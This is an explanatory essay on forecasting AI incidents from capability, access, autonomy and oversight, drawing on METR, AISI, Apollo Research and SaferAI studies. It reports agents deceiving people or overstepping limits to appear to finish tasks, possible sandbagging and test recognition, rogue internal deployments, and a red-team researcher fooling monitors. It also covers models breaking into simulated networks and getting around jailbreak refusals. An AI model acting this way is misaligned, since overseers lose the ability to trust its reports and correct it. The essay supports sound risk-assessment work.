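The four conditions for an AI incident are capability, access, autonomy and weak oversight. No instrument measures them together the way a weather balloon measures moisture, instability and wind shear in an hour or two. Capability has several published measures, but there is no public figure for autonomy.

### Capability

Capability is what a system can do at its best, with good tools, enough time and a real attempt at the task. It is separate from what the system usually does and what it is allowed to do.

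The best-known general measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success falls as the human time rises. In simplified form:

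P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest time horizons. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

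A model with a 27-hour horizon is reliable only on much shorter tasks. If b were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A hospital cares about the 99% success rate, but 5% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. This possible bias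 remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

Estimates also become less precise when a test has too few hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. Equal ratios of human time also don't always correspond to equal increases in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

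The larger gap is in work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes.

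That is a good reason to doubt that AI can run a research department, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can break into a computer network. The check on a break-in is automatic, because the attacker either gets the administrator's credentials or doesn't.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted way in. A model starts on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems, and AISI gives it only the goal of taking over the research division's administrator account.

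In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 independent runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

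No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, until April 2026. AISI has struggled to keep its estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing current. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two models then beat even the faster trend.

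Zero Energy was easier than a real company's network in some ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats: the range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was also off. The missing security team probably matters most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore better at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden, a weakness that a range without defenders barely tests.

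Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This is a reason not to assume that attacks would succeed against every well-run network, but it doesn't contradict AISI's result, since the targets differed and "hardened" has no standard meaning.

OpenAI uses measurements like these to classify models under its safety framework. A model's cyber capability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify. The category describes only skill, so GPT-6.2 Astra would still be Critical on a computer with no network connection, where it could not reach other systems to attack them.

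### Access

So far, access has meant the data, tools and machines that a model can reach. The isolated computer has no access in this sense. Deliberate misuse also depends on who can use the model, so access includes that too.

Even experts can misjudge what a model can reach. AISI built Zero Energy with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Zorz explains that a misconfigured router let the models pose as computers inside the network and contact protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result therefore reflects both capability and some accidental access. A hospital's list of the systems its medication agent can reach is unlikely to be more accurate than AISI's was. There is also no good public count of how many agents can reach patient records, bank accounts or industrial machinery.

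More is known about who can use the models, because companies publish their release policies. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. It also restricts what those users can get from the model. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

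The refusal rate for a single request is a poor guide to what a patient person can obtain. If each attempt had the remaining 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would work is 1 − 0.915^20, or 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower.

Release policies lose much of their effect once anyone can download a similar model. The usual measure is how far open-weight models lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models had the same ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares scores on cyber tests, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeat its finding in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the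 institute's own tests a few months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing systems could be longer.

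AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. GPT-6 Astra was already public in late October 2026, so if a lag of six to seven months holds, a downloadable model with similar cyber skills should exist by about May 2027. Counting past incidents could not produce this forecast. The forecast could easily be wrong, and AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

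A lag measured in months also doesn't account for price. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a cheap, slightly weaker model can afford many more attempts.

Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to it and also removes the developer's oversight. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. A forecaster who treated wide access and lack of oversight as independent would underestimate how often they occur together.

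### Autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system can proceed before a person has to approve what it does. It depends on the rules around the system rather than on the system's capability. A program from the 1990s that reorders drugs whenever stock runs low has complete autonomy within its task but almost no capability.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer the most useful vocabulary. They separate three things that people often run together:

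- The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. For the hospital's agent, this is drug treatment on the wards.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system, such as a connection to the ordering software.
- Permissions are what the system has authority to do with its affordances, such as changing an order without a nurse's signature.

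Here, affordances are part of access, and permissions are part of autonomy. The deployment context mostly determines how bad a mistake would be. Separating affordances from permissions is useful because a connection to the ordering software may allow both reading and writing. If the agent's job is only to flag conflicting orders, the hospital can keep the connection and withdraw permission to write.

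Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations list every action an affordance makes possible, including harmful ones, and then grant only the permissions the task requires. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of their work, explains that they emphasise permissions because organisations can change these now, whereas methods for governing AI by its capabilities are still immature.

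The framework produces a description, not a score. A hospital could calculate its own score as the share of the agent's actions that need no approval. If the agent changes 1,000 orders a day and a nurse has to sign 50 of them, the share is 95%. But if those 50 include every order for insulin and opioids, 95% greatly overstates the agent's dangerous autonomy, so the hospital would need to weight the actions by the harm they could do. Nobody publishes such figures for AI agents in general.

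GPT-6.2 Astra worked alone for a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, which shows that it can work without help. But the length of unassisted runs doesn't measure how many organisations let it work that way.

An agent's formal permissions can also differ from what it can do in practice. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. A more ordinary problem already exists wherever people approve things in bulk. Suppose a nurse has to approve every change an agent proposes, and 200 arrive each hour. The nurse has 18 seconds for each, and may stop reading them after a week of sensible proposals. The agent formally has no autonomy, but the hospital's oversight of it is weak.

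### Oversight

Oversight is weak when no person or monitor is likely to notice a harmful action and stop it before the damage is done. The chance of success is a product of three factors:

P(stopped) = share of actions monitored × P(flagged | monitored) × P(stopped in time | flagged)

Companies mostly publish the first factor, coverage. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include an alignment evaluation required before internal use and universal monitoring, which covers 100% of the model's actions and includes its written reasoning. The rates of detection and timely response are not public, but if, hypothetically, the monitor flagged 80% of harmful actions and staff responded in time to half of the flags, the company would stop 40% of harmful actions and could not raise that share by increasing coverage. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes work on the missing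 second factor, which aims to learn how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes as models improve.

A security test that did not involve AI shows why the third factor should be measured separately. Testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency staged attacks on a water facility and a government organisation, and gained initial access to both. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water facility quickly detected and blocked the testers, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. An inspector who checked only whether the government organisation's monitoring worked would have missed this failure.

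Outside evaluators can check whether a company's account of its oversight is true. They increasingly have real access, but there are limits on what they can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know that an independent evaluator reviewed the evidence, but they have to take the reasons for its verdict largely on trust. An evaluator who visits for a few weeks also can't stop a harmful action after leaving, so these visits can help assess a company's oversight but can't replace it.

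### When a model recognises the test

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then act differently from how they would in real use. Apollo Research warns that this "evaluation awareness" can undermine security assessments, and argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access to models' internals.

A model might deliberately underperform on an evaluation if it associates a high score with restrictions on its use, which would make its measured capability too low. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, which makes scores too high. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be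 misleading. These checks are sensible, but they work only if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning and OpenAI answers accurately.

The possibility that a model deliberately underperformed casts doubt on its failures but not on its honest successes. The Astra models' successes on the Zero Energy range are therefore solid evidence of ability, whether or not the models recognised it as a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are slightly weaker evidence of inability, though it probably did lack the ability.

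Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable, because there the reassuring result is that nothing bad happened. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test:

observed rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × 2%

If the model recognises half of the tests, the observed rate is 1%. If its successor recognises 90% of them, the observed rate falls fivefold to 0.2%, even though the new model is as dangerous as the old one.

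An evaluator who knew that the successor recognised 90% of the tests could correct for this by dividing 0.2% by 0.1, which gives 2% again. In practice, evaluators see only the cases in which the model mentions the test in its reasoning. If it mentions half of them, the evaluator will think it recognised only 45% of the tests, and the corrected estimate will be 0.36%, less than a fifth of the true rate. Models can also mistake a real system for a simulation, which contributed to several real break-ins during security tests in 2026.

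### Motives, targets and triggers

The four conditions may not be enough. Another condition belongs on the list only if it changes the chance of an incident even when the original four stay the same, and people can observe it beforehand.

A capable model with wide access and no supervision will not extort money from a hospital unless somebody wants it to, or it has acquired a goal of its own that leads it to do so. Human motives are hard to observe beforehand, but how much this matters depends on the number of users. If one user in a million would attack a hospital if they could, 10 million users would include about ten such people, and a forecaster can treat the motive as present. If only 1,000 vetted users have the model, the chance that even one of them has the motive is about 0.1%. A separate entry for human intent therefore adds little to a national forecast for widely available models,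 but it adds a lot to a forecast for a particular hospital that has just received a threat.

A model's own misaligned goal, one that its developers did not intend, is harder to assess. Evaluators look for such goals mainly by testing behaviour, the method that test recognition undermines most. Stix and colleagues leave models' propensities out of their practical framework because these are still so poorly understood. That is reasonable for deciding which permissions to grant, but a forecaster has to include an estimate, even a very uncertain one, because loss of control depends in large part on what the model is inclined to do.

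Exposed targets meet both requirements easily. A target is exposed if the available capability is enough to harm it. (This differs from exposure in the earlier sense, which is the amount of use.) Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* examines a case in which the exposure has a start and an end. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Until the update arrives, anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

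The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it is easy to measure in days, and shortening it lowers the risk without any change to the AI. The number of known flaws is a less helpful measure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an "onslaught" of critical disclosures in October 2026 and an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities. A rising count may mean that software is getting safer, because people can repair a flaw once it is disclosed. It may also mean that attackers have more to work with until the repairs arrive, and probably both are true for a while.

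Exposed targets make a serious AI incident more likely, just as wet ground makes a flash flood more likely. The same model can cause severe harm at a company with outdated software and only minor problems at one that has installed its updates.

A trigger fails the second requirement because people usually can't observe it until it happens. If forecasters learned to foresee a certain kind of trigger, they could treat it as a condition. Some triggers are already partly foreseeable. Staff at the hospital can know that an update is due on Thursday night and put an extra pharmacist on duty, even though they can't know that the update will swap two units of measurement.

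### Apollo's state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues similarly separate conditions from triggers for loss of control. They call the dangerous combination of conditions a "state of vulnerability". Apollo Research describes it more fully as a state in which at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could acquire by itself, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions for a single catalyst to realistically cause a major loss of control. The catalyst is either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error that does not involve a misaligned goal.

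Apollo counts only severe outcomes as loss of control and calls anything milder a "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control, the lower threshold, causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction.

Society could enter this state in two ways. Companies and governments might give powerful systems broad permissions in sensitive places, such as military or energy networks, because the benefits are immediate. Or a system might exploit weaknesses to extend its own access. Apollo expects that both could happen together.

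This state is the closest equivalent to a tornado watch in the literature on loss of control, because the conditions are in place but nothing has happened yet. It lacks the threshold a forecaster would need, since Stix and colleagues do not say how much capability or which permissions are "enough". They also explicitly give no estimate of the risk, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the state already exists.

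The definition also leaves out oversight, which appears only later, among the measures for keeping a loss of control "suspended". Two systems with identical permissions would count as equally vulnerable even if one had an excellent monitor and the other had none, so a forecaster should add oversight to the definition.

Misalignment is also an odd choice for a catalyst, and a malfunction fits the word much better. A model could have a misaligned goal for months without any opportunity to act on it. During that time the goal is a condition, and the trigger is whatever provides the opportunity, such as a new permission.

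Apollo Research considers it highly implausible that loss of control would never occur once society is in this state, because every change in capabilities or permissions is another "roll of the dice". That conclusion depends on how the chance of loss of control changes over time. With a constant 1% chance each year, the probability of at least one event reaches 50% after 69 years and keeps rising towards certainty. If better safeguards halved the chance every year, starting from the same 1%, the probability of it ever happening would be about 2%. Apollo gives reasons to expect upward pressure on the yearly chance, such as economic incentives to grant more permissions, but these don't establish how fast it will rise or fall.

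### Different incidents, different lists

Meteorologists need separate lists of ingredients for tornadoes and flash floods, and AI incidents differ at least as much.

| Condition | Cyberattack | Chatbot harms a user | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | Fluent conversation is enough | High |
| Access | The attacker can use the model, and the model can reach the target | A vulnerable person can use the chatbot | Broad, or the system can extend it |
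| Autonomy | Useful, but a person can direct each step | None needed | Broad |
| Weak oversight | At the AI company and at the target | In private conversations | Over the system's own actions |
| Motive | A human attacker's | None needed | A misaligned goal, or none if the cause is a malfunction |
| Exposed target | Unpatched software | A person in crisis | Systems whose failure would spread |

All three incidents need some capability, some access, weak oversight and an exposed target, but a chatbot can harm a user without any autonomy or motive. In a cyberattack, the target's security team may still catch the intruder if the AI company misses the misuse. When a teenager talks to a chatbot at night, there may be nobody outside the AI company to notice a problem.

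Greater capability can increase some risks and reduce others. It makes a cyberattack more likely to succeed, but a chatbot that is better at recognising distress may do less harm. The estimated share of bad responses in ChatGPT conversations about self-harm fell sharply in 2025, while models in general were becoming more capable. An index that added up capability, access, autonomy and weak oversight, using the same weights for every type of incident, would therefore be misleading for at least one type.

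The hospital's medication agent fits none of the three columns. It could harm patients without anyone intending it and without unusual capabilities, if it is reliable enough for the hospital to trust it with prescriptions but still gets some wrong. The most exposed patients are those on drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner whose useful dose is close to a dangerous one.

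## From conditions to a risk estimate

A hospital can list everything its medication agent is able and allowed to do and still not know whether the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. Estimating that chance from the list requires deciding how much each condition matters and how the conditions combine. Most AI companies' safety frameworks instead use a simpler rule that doesn't require a risk estimate.

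### Capability thresholds

The rule has the form "if the model can do this, we must have these safeguards". OpenAI's Critical category for cyber skill is one such threshold. The company tests a model and, if the model has crossed the threshold, adds safeguards before going further. Nobody has to estimate how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts on AI risk management, says that capability tests have the advantages of being fairly simple and avoiding uncertain estimates of likelihood and severity. The memo also lists weaknesses. A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better attempt might get more out of it. Tests can miss the danger from a model whose skills are very uneven, and they don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

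*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. A threshold establishes whether one condition is present, but not how likely the other conditions are to be present too, or how likely an incident is when they all are.

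Someone who knows only that a model has crossed a threshold knows little about the size of the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does.

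It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If a framework set its threshold at twice the previous pace, whether Anthropic had crossed it would depend on the choice of analysis.

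Caputo and colleagues would prefer to sort AI systems by expected harm. For example, society might accept a system with an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject one where those chances are 95% and 5%. They recommend numerical estimates where possible and systematic scenarios otherwise. They would use capability thresholds, which most companies use now, only as a last resort.

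They consider cyberattacks a good candidate for numbers, because attacks are common and often reported, and minor harms will probably come before major ones. Loss of control is much harder to quantify. (Three of the memo's authors also worked on the cyber models described below, so they are recommending a method they helped develop.)

### Warning levels that follow misbehaviour

Intelligence analysts look for signs that usually come before an attack, such as troops gathering near a border. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method, called indications and warning, to AI systems that escape their operators' control. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would in theory be a sign of danger, and an "indication" is a documented case of it. The institute, a think tank, proposes seven indicators:

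- scheming, or covertly pursuing a misaligned goal
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

The warning level depends mostly on where and how often people observe these behaviours.

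| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large |

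These levels are therefore partly a count of events. If a vendor gave every hospital's agent permission to change prescriptions, the level would stay the same until some of the agents misbehaved. Still, counting events at levels 1 to 3 can give earlier warning than counting harms, because those events can be harmless and should be much more common than disasters.

The counts, like those in the incident databases, rise with exposure. If agents acquire resources without authorisation once in every 10 million hours of work, there is one case every two years at 5 million hours a year, and 20 cases a year at 200 million. The level could then rise from 2 to 3 even though each hour is as safe as before. Better monitoring would also raise the level, while models that recognise tests would keep it down.

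The institute says all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real deployments, which implies at least level 2. It argues that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a priority for governments. But it doesn't assign a probability to any level, so nobody can check whether disasters follow level 3 more often than level 2.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

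In November 2025 METR set itself the goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It published the first result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential details it could disclose. METR assessed companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch.

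METR examined whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. It also examined how well such a deployment would survive security measures of different strengths. Means depend mostly on capability, and opportunity depends on access and weak oversight. Motive is the model's own inclination and is the hardest of these conditions to observe.

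For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR assessed agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on benchmarks of models' inclinations or staged demonstrations of misalignment.

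The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors could read it. But a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to do what the researcher did.

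METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months" as capabilities advanced.

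METR's method is very close to a storm forecaster's. METR examined the ingredients separately, asked whether they overlapped, identified the one that was lacking, and judged that it was coming. Unlike a storm forecaster, it gave no probability. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean 5% and another 60%, and nobody can score a forecast of a substantial increase in the coming months without knowing how large an increase to look for and by what date.

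*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives some support to this caution. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a few months ahead. This is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate but a weaker reason to give no estimate, because a forecaster who is very unsure can still say 20%, and others can later compare a series of such forecasts with what happened.

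METR discloses other limits of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers would not have known if one with alarming results had left. Companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact details, and METR pointed out redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

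METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of 5 December, its home page listed no second report covering several companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only one later exercise, the study of research speed at Anthropic from August to October. It also sets out how developers could produce evidence on three topics: what their internal incidents reveal about alignment, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating their research. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

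These studies may provide better evidence about each company than the pilot did. But nobody has yet asked the same four companies the same questions again, so there is no second set of answers to compare with the first.

### A cyberattack in four factors

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has gone furthest towards a numerical estimate. In its cyber models, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected damage from one kind of attack in a year:

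risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per successful attack

They built nine of these models. "OC" in the table stands for operational capacity, which ranges from OC1 (an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000) to OC5 (a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
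| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords, then extortion | Small and medium organisations with valuable data |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure facilities |
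| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure facilities |
| OC5 | Espionage | Defence, government and communications |

The researchers favoured attacks that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to benefit from AI, so the nine they chose don't cover all cyber risk. The method also wouldn't work for an entirely new kind of attack, because there would be no history to start from.

**The chance of success.** Each attack consists of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. The researchers keep a step only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. An attacker must then succeed at every step:

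P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

If any step has zero probability, the whole product is zero. The vertical bars show that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, which matters because the steps are related. A group that has got past the first defence probably has more skill or a weaker target than average, so it is more likely to succeed at the next step.

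To save work, the researchers ask for each step's probability given only the step before it. This is exact if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise, it can miss dependencies between steps that aren't adjacent.

The researchers first estimate all four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They base these estimates on reports from security companies, government agencies and police, so the calculation begins with past frequencies. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability.

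Two benchmarks measure AI ability: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. An expert considers a task from one of them and estimates, for example, how many groups would attempt a given attack each year if an AI could solve every task up to that difficulty. Ransomware against small firms requires 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. Each estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and repeat the exercise.

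No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware groups, so this part of the model relies on judgement, and few experts supplied it. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, but only nine took part, and they covered just one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

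**From estimates to a distribution.** Multiplying the best guesses would give the wrong average. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 groups, but the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 90. The researchers use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6 = (10 + 80 + 90) / 6 = 30

The average is 50% higher than the best guess because there is more room above it than below.

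The researchers therefore use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The products show how likely different amounts of damage are, given what the experts believe.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the connection between those values. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 5% chance of success each, and another expects 30 with a 15% chance. The first predicts 0.5 successful attacks and the second 4.5, for an average of 2.5. Averaging the two factors separately would give 20 × 0.10 = 2. The higher figure is right for this pair because the expert who expects more attacks also expects them to succeed more often.

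### What the cyber models found

Small changes in several factors can multiply into a large change in risk. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $47.5 million | 2.4 |

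Expected damage more than doubles even though no factor rises by more than half. In SaferAI's own results, too, no single one of the four factors drives the increase across all the scenarios. AI seems to increase both the number and the quality of attacks, and it doesn't consistently help amateurs more than professionals or the reverse.

For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate rose most for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised emails and researching victims. Estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best systems in the study solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Today's models can take over the UK's hardest simulated network unaided, so the hypothetical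 case is probably now more relevant.

The two exceptions are ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, where estimated risk fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the drop also came from the AI model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates for a world without AI. In the example of 20 groups, suppose the best guess with AI rises to 22, with a range of 15 to 35. The average is then (15 + 88 + 35) / 6 = 23, down from 30, so the calculated risk falls even though the best guess has risen.

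The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities diverged further as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

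A well-informed expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the estimates from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong.

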